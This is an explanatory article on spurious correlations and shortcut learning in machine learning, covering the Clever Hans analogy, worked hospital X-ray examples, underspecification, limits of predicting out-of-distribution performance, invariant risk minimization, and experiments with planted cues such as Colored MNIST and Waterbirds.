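# Spurious correlations in machine learning and the limits of predicting performance before deployment

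## What a spurious correlation is and why a test score can hide it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a property of the inputs and the correct answer that holds in the data developers use to build a model but not in all the conditions where people will use the model. A model that relies on such an association can score well in testing and fail in use. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a program that detects grass will label most of them correctly but fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected such failures from image recognition, language processing, game-playing programs and hiring software. Different research communities had studied them under names such as dataset bias and covariate shift. The paper treated them as symptoms of one problem, which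 it called shortcut learning.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

Here, a model is a rule that turns an input into an answer, and developers obtain it from examples instead of writing it by hand. Each example pairs an input, such as a chest X-ray, with a label, which is the answer the developers want ("pneumonia" or "healthy"). During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the rule to reduce its average error over the examples. In a neural network, the adjustable parts are a large set of numbers called weights. Nothing in this procedure specifies how the rule should arrive at its answers. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a network learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives only pictures and labels, with no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird. The rule can therefore come to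 rely on any cue, meaning any property of the input that helps predict the label. The property the designers intended the model to use, here the look of the bird itself, is called the core feature.

A rule could also fit its examples by memorising them one by one. To guard against this, developers set aside a random portion of the examples before training and score the finished model on that portion. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this held-out test is at the heart of the vast majority of machine-learning benchmarks. Because the split is random, the held-out portion shares the regularities of the training portion, including those that arose by accident when someone collected the data. A rule that relies on one of these accidental regularities will therefore pass the test. Researchers describe data from the same source as the training data as in-distribution (or "i.i.d.", for independent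 and identically distributed) and data from another source as out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, for instance because the hospital, the camera or the year has changed.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would fit these data and pass a held-out test: judge by shape, count white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The network had learned to use position, and when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns at every position in a picture, could not have taken this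 shortcut, so the outcome depended on the choice of network as well as on the pictures.

### Clever Hans

The usual comparison for this problem is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century, claiming it could read, count and do sums by tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing this claim by alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, two people each whispered one number in his ear. He got 29 of 31 sums right when they knew the total and 3 of 31 when neither knew the other's number.

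Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number. Questioners made it involuntarily, and onlookers who did not know about it never noticed it, however closely they watched.

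Von Osten's demonstrations worked much like a held-out test. The questions varied, but the person asking them normally knew the answers, so new questions could not reveal that Hans was relying on cues from the questioner. An earlier series of Pfungst's trials shows how a careless check can also miss a cue. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could say whether Hans had seen the questioner over the edge. He was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them as "unseen", as von Osten did, would have found that Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner, and would have concluded that he needed no visual signal.

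Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, applied the comparison to software that analyses music, and used the word "horse" for a system that appears to solve a problem but does not. He criticised researchers in his field for taking agreement with a dataset's labels as proof that a system was using the relevant properties of the music. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, apply the analogy to machine learning in general.

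### Two hospitals and a marker

Suppose a dataset pools 500 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and each hospital prints its own marker on the film. Pneumonia is present in 400 of the patients (80%) from hospital A and 100 (20%) from hospital B.

One possible rule uses only the marker, labeling a film "pneumonia" if it has A's marker and "healthy" otherwise. It is correct for 400 films from A and 400 from B, or 80% of the total. Another rule uses the lungs, with a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of the ill) and a specificity of 80% (it clears 80% of the healthy). It is correct for 400 of the 500 ill patients and 400 of the 500 healthy ones, also 80%. Both rules would score about 80% on a held-out test of a random fifth of the films, and a larger test would only bring both scores closer to 80%.

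Hospital C prints no marker on its films, and half its patients have pneumonia. The marker rule labels every patient there healthy, so it scores 50% and misses everyone who is ill. The lung rule still scores 80%, provided the disease looks the same on C's films.

| Share of correct answers | Marker rule | Lung rule |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, A and B together | 80% | 80% |
| Ill patients at A | 100% | 80% |
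| Healthy patients at A | 0% | 80% |
| Ill patients at B | 0% | 80% |
| Healthy patients at B | 100% | 80% |
| Hospital C, half the patients ill | 50% | 80% |

The held-out films did contain evidence of the difference, because the marker rule's worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst, is zero. But only someone who split the results by hospital and diagnosis would find that out, since the overall accuracy of 80% doesn't reveal it. The tie is an example of what researchers call underspecification. If the disease rates had been 90% and 10%, the marker rule would have scored highest, at 90%, creating a structural conflict between the best test score and the designers' intention. The example is plausible, since Geirhos and colleagues cite a real pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospital systems.

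A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data, such as the association between A's marker and pneumonia in the example. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned and that relies on such a correlation. People who use the terms loosely treat them as the same, but Steinmann and colleagues also make this distinction. *UNMASK* (2026), which concerns programs that classify text, adds that a trained model may rely on only some of the spurious correlations in its data. A list of suspicious correlations is therefore only a list of shortcuts the model might have learned.

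*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a compact formal version. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label beyond what the core part already supplies:

P(label | core, spurious) ≠ P(label | core).

In deployment the two sides are equal. The marker fits this definition. Among patients whose lungs the lung rule classifies as clear, 80 of 160 at hospital A are ill, compared with 20 of 340 at hospital B. The marker therefore moves the probability of illness from 6% to 50% even when the lung rule gives the same result. Hospital C has no marker, so this cannot happen there.

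Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations by origin. The link between bird and background exists in the world, because waterbirds spend more time near water. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures is linked to the birds only because of how someone gathered the sample. More careful sampling can remove the link to the signature, but the link between waterbirds and water will still exist in the world.

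### What "spurious" means

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Machine-learning researchers usually mean something else. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) framed spuriousness in causal terms. In 126 papers (44%), a correlation was spurious if it failed to generalise to new data. In 104 (36%) it was spurious if it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) if using it did harm, and in 53 (18%) if a human would not use it. Many papers combined several of these criteria.

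The different meanings of "spurious" don't all cover the same correlations. Bell and Wang illustrate the causal meaning with the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable, so a model could reasonably predict tides from moonlight. A correlation can also generalise and still cause harm. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, because those groups attract abuse. That pattern is real and lasting, but a filter that relies on it will still censor innocent mentions. A correlation that people don't rely on may also be useful, since a program meant to outperform radiologists may have to use signs that radiologists ignore.

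From here on, "spurious correlation" has the generalisation meaning, because the question is whether a test score will carry over to other conditions. Bell and Wang fairly object that researchers who use the term this way rarely say *which* other conditions they mean. No correlation survives every conceivable change, so every correlation would count as spurious unless the conditions of use were stated. If A and B were the only hospitals that would ever run the model, and their disease rates never changed, the marker would not be spurious in this sense, even if a doctor disliked it.

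The strength of a correlation also doesn't determine whether it is spurious. Jiang and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one label and so does not determine the answer. Steinmann and colleagues reject such definitions, arguing that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and they seem to be right. If A had sent only ill patients and B only healthy ones, no film in the collection would have contradicted the marker rule, but the rule would still have failed at C. It would also have been harder to catch, because the subgroups that exposed it in the table would have been empty. These disputes remain unsettled, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

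### Four things to predict, and three places to look

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment results and real-world performance, and concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in use. But "predicting performance" covers at least four tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others: forecasting a model's average accuracy in a new setting, forecasting how several models will rank there, identifying which cases will fail, and identifying the mechanism of failure.

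If a share p of Hospital C's patients has pneumonia, the marker rule scores 1 − p there, because it is right about all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones. The lung rule scores 80% whatever p is. At p = 50%, the lung rule scores higher, 80% to 50%. At p = 10%, the marker rule scores higher, with 90%, although it never detects a case of pneumonia. Someone who fully understood the mechanism but did not know p could not predict the marker rule's average accuracy or which rule would score higher. A correct forecast of 90% would also give no information about the mechanism.

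The ranking of models also depends on which group's errors are counted. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing size to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where most blond people are women. Larger networks made fewer errors on average. But the error rate on whichever group each network classified least accurately rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for the large ones, for which that group was blond men. This happened even though training gave extra weight to rare groups.

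An average score is close to useless for predicting individual cases. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the example of a high jumper. We can predict whether she will clear a given bar if we know that she clears two metres, but not if we know only that she has cleared 85% of her attempts. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats the ability to anticipate where a system will give valid results as a goal in its own right. One approach is to train a second model, called an "assessor", on the first model's test results to predict which cases it will get right. Unaided human judgement seems a poor substitute. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Carlini that people predicted the performance of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, only marginally better than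 chance.

Before deployment, evidence for any of these forecasts can come from the training data, the trained model and the test scores. In the hospital example, counting diagnoses by hospital would show that the marker predicts the label, but not whether the model uses the marker. An experimenter could test that by covering the marker on a set of films and checking whether the answers change. This is the equivalent of Pfungst's blinders and has the same weakness, since the experimenter must first suspect the right cue and then remove it completely. The held-out scores cannot distinguish the two rules, because both rules score 80%. A batch of films from C would help even without diagnoses, because the marker rule would label them all healthy, which ought to alarm anyone who knows that the hospital treats pneumonia.

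## Why the training data do not settle what a model learns

### What a held-out test guarantees

A good score on a held-out test is evidence that a model will do about as well, on average, on further examples from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about aggregate performance on future data. As long as new examples come from that source, the only uncertainty is sampling error. In the two-hospital example, a score of 80% on 200 held-out films has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which would fall to about half a point with 20,000 films.

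The guarantee holds only while the films keep coming from hospitals A and B, in the same proportions and with the same disease rates. It does not apply to hospital C or to any single subgroup of patients at hospital A.

### Underspecification and structural conflict

Let F be all the rules that a given type of model could represent, and P the distribution that supplies the training data. The risk of a rule f is its average loss on P:

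R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)],

where x is an input, y is its label and the loss is a penalty for a wrong answer. F* is the set of rules in F whose risk is close to the lowest possible. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline (the model type, the data and the training procedure together) underspecified if it could return many different rules from F*. This does no harm as long as those rules agree on the inputs the model will meet in use. If they disagree there, the pipeline may return a bad rule even though F* contains a good one, because it selects on risk alone.

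With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the marker rule and the lung rule both have a risk of 0.2. No combination of the two cues does better, because exactly half the patients whose cues conflict are ill. Both rules therefore belong to F*.

If the disease rates are instead 90% at A and 10% at B, the lung rule still scores 80%. At A, 130 patients have lungs that look clear, but 90 of them are ill, so the best guess for them is still "ill". By the same arithmetic, the best guess at B is "healthy" whatever the lungs look like. The marker rule now scores 90%, and no rule based on these two cues can beat it on the held-out test. This is structural conflict, because F* no longer contains the rule the designers wanted. The marker rule overtakes the lung rule when the disease rate at A passes 80%, the accuracy of the lung rule. With rates of 70% and 30%, the lung rule would have scored higher on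 the held-out test.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a real case of structural conflict, in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, so getting the best possible score on such photographs requires using the ink. In use, the network would see lesions that no doctor had marked yet. If developers train a model twice, both copies should have the same defect under structural conflict, but they can have different defects under underspecification. Researchers have measured such differences by retraining models with new random seeds.

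An epidemic model shows underspecification with only two unknowns. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But under the standard equations, infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and under 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early counts, the starting value of D determined which forecast the fitting procedure produced.

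More data from the same source would not remove the problem. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, describe a family of distributions that differ in one factor only:

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y).

In the hospital example, y is the diagnosis, z is the hospital and x is the film. Only the middle factor, the link between diagnosis and hospital, changes between members of the family. A training set comes from a single member, where that link is fixed, so we cannot tell from it that the link would change elsewhere. The best predictor for one member can do worse on another than a guess that ignores the input. If the 90% and 10% rates at A and B were swapped, the marker rule would score 10%, while tossing a coin would score 50%.

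### A linear model with two perfect cues

The choice between equally good rules can be worked out by hand in a small enough model. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and give each input a core feature x1 = y and a cue x2 = k·y, where k is a positive number that sets the scale of the cue. The model's output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training adjusts the two weights to reduce the squared error. On these data the squared error is

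(w1 + k·w2 − 1)².

The error is zero for every pair of weights with w1 + k·w2 = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature, (0, 1/k) use only the cue, and infinitely many other pairs use both. All of them get a perfect held-out score.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here that direction is always proportional to (1, k), so weights that start at zero stay on the line through (1, k). They come to rest where this line meets the zero-error condition:

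(w1, w2) = (1, k) / (1 + k²).

This is the zero-error solution with the smallest weights. If the cue reverses sign in use, so that x2 = −k·y, the output becomes

y(1 − k²) / (1 + k²).

| k | Weight on core feature | Weight on cue | Output in training | Output after the cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | y | 0.8y |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | y | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | y | −0.8y |

After the reversal, the model is right every time at k = 1/3, gives no answer at k = 1 and is wrong every time at k = 3. Yet both features correlate perfectly with the label at every k, so a table of correlations would look the same in all three cases. The weight on the cue is also a poor guide, since it is 0.3 in both the best case and the worst. The cue's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its scale, and the scale can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Recording the cue in metres instead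 of centimetres would divide k by 100. The result also depends on the starting weights. Training that began at (1, 0) would have no error to reduce, so the weights would never change.

Someone who knew k, the starting weights and the training procedure could predict this model's behaviour exactly. For a network that reads images, nobody has the list of features and their scales that such a prediction would require.

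Near-duplicate features also occur in real linear models. A polygenic risk score is a weighted sum of genetic variants, many of which are so closely correlated that researchers keep only one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. The scores did about equally well on held-out data from the mostly British training population, but their performance varied far more on a "non-British" population. The rank correlation between performance on the two populations was only 0.135, so choosing the score that did best on the British test would have helped very little with predictions for the non-British population.

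### Why exceptions in the data may not be enough

In the linear example, no training case contradicted the cue. Most real datasets contain some exceptions, such as a cow on sand, but these often fail to steer training towards the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. Earlier explanations assumed either that the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, so that the cue adds information, or that the cue is easier to learn, which is simplicity bias. They designed tasks that rule out both explanations. The core feature determines the label completely, a linear rule is enough to use it, and the cue takes only two values and sometimes disagrees with the label.

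Their smallest task has four kinds of example: cows and camels, each on grass and on sand. They fitted a max-margin classifier, which is the linear rule with the smallest weights that still puts every training example on the correct side by a fixed margin. It ignored the background, however rare the exceptions (cows on sand and camels on grass) were. Real datasets must therefore have some property that this one lacks, and the researchers identified one, which they called a geometric skew. With real images of handwritten digits, the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of examples. (They did not explain this, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the hard cases.) Separating a few exceptions by shape therefore takes much smaller weights than separating the whole dataset by shape. A rule can keep its weights small by using the background for the majority and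 using shape only as much as the exceptions require.

Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. For a cue with values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier's weight on the cue, w, satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then shifts the output by at least 1.6, which is enough to push an example with a margin of 1 across the decision boundary. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and reversing the cue does little harm. The lower bound on the weight is uninformative once r reaches 0.25.

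Even without the geometric skew, a model can still rely on the cue, because gradient descent reaches the max-margin solution only after infinite time. At the start of training, all examples affect the weights about equally. If the cue agrees with the label in 90% of them, the net update to its weight is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of what it would be if the cue always agreed. As the model fits the examples better, the updates get smaller, so training corrects this early mistake very slowly. The cue's share of the output falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a statistical skew.

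One experiment isolated the effect of how often a cue agrees with the label in neural networks' training data. The first dataset contained two copies of every picture, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. The second repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Both datasets contained the same distinct pictures, so their geometry was the same. Networks trained on the ten-to-one dataset were still more vulnerable to a change in the cue than those trained on the balanced one, both with handwritten digits and with small colour photographs. An audit that first removed duplicates would have found no difference between the datasets.

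In another experiment, the researchers tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tinted all the test pictures green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the fall to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would see by looking at the pictures.

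The proofs cover linear models on these easy tasks. In this setting, the two skews seem to account for all the failures, since a model relies on the cue only when at least one skew is present. For deep networks on harder tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues expect many other causes of failure, and they leave open whether a single remedy could address them all.

### What unlabelled data from a new site add

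Developers can often get inputs from a new site without labels. Such data show how often two rules disagree. If the lung rule and the marker rule disagree on a share d of the films, exactly one of them is right each time. If the lung rule is right in a share s of the disagreements, its accuracy exceeds the marker rule's by

d(2s − 1).

At hospital C, where half the patients are ill, the two rules disagree on half the films (d = 0.5), and the lung rule is right on 80% of those (s = 0.8). The lung rule therefore leads by 30 points (80% against 50%). Someone with only the films could work out d but not s. If most of the shadows on C's films were harmless old scars, so that s was 0.2, the marker rule would lead by 30 points on the same films.

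In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on predicting a model's accuracy at a new site. Even if developers know the full training distribution and the distribution of inputs at the new site, the accuracy of a model about which nothing is assumed is identifiable if and only if assumptions about how the two sites differ determine the probability of each label given each input at the new site. Working out the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible rule for the new site.

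Two common assumptions can lead to different accuracy estimates from the same films. Under "covariate shift", the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same probability of each label. Under "label shift", the mix of labels changes but each label keeps the same probability of each input. Suppose the only input is whether a film shows a shadow on the lungs. In the pooled data from A and B, 80% of patients with a shadow are ill, as are 20% of those without one. At C, 32% of films show a shadow. Under covariate shift, 39% of C's patients are therefore ill, so the marker rule, which labels them all healthy, is 61% accurate. Under label shift, 20% must be ill to produce that share of shadows, so the rule is 80% accurate. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with overlapping bell curves, in which any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

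*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies the related task of using labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another to train a model for the second. It examines three assumptions: that the inputs from the two sources are similar, that a single rule does well on both, and that covariate shift holds. If either of the first two is dropped, the other two assumptions do not guarantee success. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states this formally. For any learning method and any sample sizes, there is a task on which, with probability at least one half, the method has an error rate of at least one half.

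According to the survey, the standard bounds on a model's error at a new site add three terms: the error at the old site, a measure of how far the inputs differ between the sites, and the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves on both. Developers can estimate the first two from the data they have, but estimating the third usually requires labels from the new site.

### Assuming that something stays the same

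These proofs construct a bad case for each method, and one can object that hospitals do not choose their films to defeat a model. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that readers have taken the result of Ben-David and colleagues too pessimistically, because the proof has no implications for problems that would be efficiently learnable without the shift. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner proved that unlabelled data from the new source help in some settings. A practical method from Garg and colleagues estimates accuracy from a model's confidence, and its estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods on a range of shifts.

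The objection is right that an impossibility proof does not show how often failures occur. But the change at hospital C was not adversarial, since the hospital just prints no marker. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every other, must fail on some shifts. Any guarantee about a new site depends on an assumption about what stays the same there, and data from a single source cannot confirm that assumption.

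One such assumption is that the core relationship stays constant across sources while spurious ones vary. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which removes the evidence of which relationships vary. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable. The paper proposes keeping the sources apart as "environments" and looking for a representation of the input, Φ(x), for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. For common loss functions, this means the average label for a given value of Φ(x) is the same in every environment.

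In their worked example, X1 is a cause of the quantity Y, and X2 is an effect of it:

Y = X1 + noise, X2 = Y + noise.

X1 and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while the noise in X2 has a variance of 1 in both. A regression of Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables gives X2 a coefficient of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. The reason to discard X2 is that its coefficient changes between environments, even though including it reduces the error in both.

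Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a rule based on shape could score at most 75%. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while their method gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A held-out test drawn from the training environments would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, because colour still predicts the label there.

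The method needs suitable environments, and hospitals A and B would be a bad pair. At the original disease rates, 94% of patients with a lung shadow are ill at A but only 50% at B, so the shadow fails the invariance condition. The marker passes because each marker occurs at only one hospital, which leaves no second rate to compare. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance the method is meant to find. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that several rules may be invariant, and that the one with the best results in the training environments can still do poorly in new ones.

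The number of training environments matters too. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data in which some features keep a fixed relationship with the label and others vary by environment. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization recovers the intended rule only if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. Otherwise, some rule that uses only the varying features has a lower training risk than the intended one. Images can have a great many varying features, but Nagarajan and colleagues note that most practical datasets of this kind have no more than three or four training sources. Arjovsky and colleagues had found that two environments were often enough in their experiments, but could not prove a guarantee for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that in the nonlinear case a rule can come close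 to satisfying the method's objective and behave almost exactly like the intended rule in every training environment, yet have nearly zero accuracy where the correlations reverse.

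## Experiments with planted cues: which one the model picks

Theory alone does not settle which of several cues that predict the label a network will use, so researchers build datasets whose cues they control. They add a cue that agrees with the label in a known share of the training examples, train a network, and then test it on examples where the cue carries no information or points to the wrong label. If the test examples are otherwise unchanged, only the cue can have caused a fall in accuracy. Some researchers also train a second network on the same examples without the cue, to check that the core feature can be learned from them, and if that network fails too, the cue was not the problem.

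### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST, a red and green version of the MNIST handwritten digits that is now a standard test bed. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). When colour and digit conflict in training, colour is right almost twice as often, so the best possible rule for the training source uses colour alone. Colored MNIST is therefore a case of structural conflict, and a network that fails on it has followed the cue that was better in training. As a control, Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on greyscale copies. It scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test environment, so the digits were learnable and the colour caused the failure.

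In Waterbirds, the label depends only on the bird, so a network could get a perfect score without using the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the dataset by combining bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another, usually putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The researchers trained a standard image network on these pictures and ran the same test on CelebA and MultiNLI, two datasets whose cues nobody had planted. CelebA contains the celebrity photographs described earlier, in which few blond people are men. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to accompany the label "contradiction".

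| Dataset | Cue | Smallest group in training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 56 of 4,795 (1.2%) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 (0.7%) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Accuracy on the training examples was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so the training results did not show that the model would do poorly on some groups in testing. Average test accuracy barely showed it either. If waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the test pictures, getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by only about half a point.

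This gap alone does not show that the background caused it, since 56 pictures may be too few to learn from against any background. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested the background's effect more directly. They kept the share of exceptions fixed and made the background less prominent by blanking out patches of it or removing its colour. Accuracy rose on birds pictured against the "wrong" background, although the training set contained no more of them than before.

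### When every cue is equally good

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on simple drawings in which several cues varied together, so that each cue alone predicted the label perfectly. For instance, label 1 might go with small red squares, label 2 with medium green ellipses and label 3 with large blue triangles. A network trained on these drawings would then label a small green triangle 1 if it used size, 2 if it used colour and 3 if it used shape.

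All three types of network the researchers tested relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Two of them, a plain feed-forward network and a Vision Transformer, named the other cues with 33.3% accuracy, which is chance for three labels. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet-20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The order hardly changed over ten random starts. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied most on size.

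Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule. Far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to produce a simple one. Their estimates of each cue's complexity correlated well with the preferences they observed.

In an earlier experiment, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how completely a simple cue can displace the others (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*). They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the labels. The boundary needs one piece if low values of the cue mean one label and high values mean the other, and four if the labels alternate across five bands of values.

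For their image test, the researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four well-known image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, but after the digits were shuffled, the outputs no longer had any relation to the label. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%, so the four networks could have learned the vehicle cue but did not use it.

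In a synthetic version, Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They scored the networks by AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Randomising all 249 complex cues left the AUC at 1, while randomising the simple cue reduced it to 0.5. Max-margin theory predicts that the networks would use all the cues, because doing so separates the classes more widely. The researchers proved that a small network trained by gradient descent can put far more weight on a simple cue than on a complex one, even when the simple cue separates the classes much less widely.

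Developers sometimes monitor a model's confidence at a new site to detect a distribution shift. In these experiments, confidence stayed the same when the complex cues contradicted the simple one, so such monitoring could miss the shift.

### When the weaker cue wins

Training can make a model rely on a worse cue even when a better one would give higher held-out accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple cue until it could predict only 95% of labels, and left the complex cues perfectly predictive. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple cue alone and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on held-out data. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Adding the simple cue therefore lowered held-out accuracy, and an extensive search over learning rates and other training settings did not fix the problem.

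*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) varied how often an easy cue was right while keeping a hard cue right 90% of the time. A network could extract the easy cue with a single weighted sum. The hard cue depended on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on and which no weighted sum can compute. Even when the easy cue was right only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard cue.

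Hermann and colleagues (2023) separated a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In their main experiments, two numbers predicted the label, and they made one more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before mixing both into the input. They measured "shortcut bias" as a network's reliance on the more available cue minus the statistically best classifier's reliance on it, so justified use of the cue did not count. With a large enough factor, networks relied more on the more available cue even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers.

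Linear models showed little bias because both cues were imperfect. One linear rule therefore had the lowest error, and rescaling a cue did not change that rule's predictions. In the earlier linear example, the scale of the cue determined which cue the model relied on because both cues were perfect, so infinitely many rules tied for the lowest error.

For a very wide network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived a condition for which cue has more influence. Let a be the factor that scales a cue and μ its signal strength, defined so that the cue's predictivity is the share of a standard bell curve lying below μ. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 if

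a1·μ1 > a2·μ2.

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. A cue that is right 85% of the time therefore overtakes one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is about 1.24 times as large. A cue that is right only 60% of the time needs a factor of about five. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the difference, not its size. (The two sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth.)

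Size has a similar effect in pictures. When the researchers drew a coloured circle and a coloured square and let both colours predict the label, an image network relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. This may help explain why backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object, often become shortcuts.

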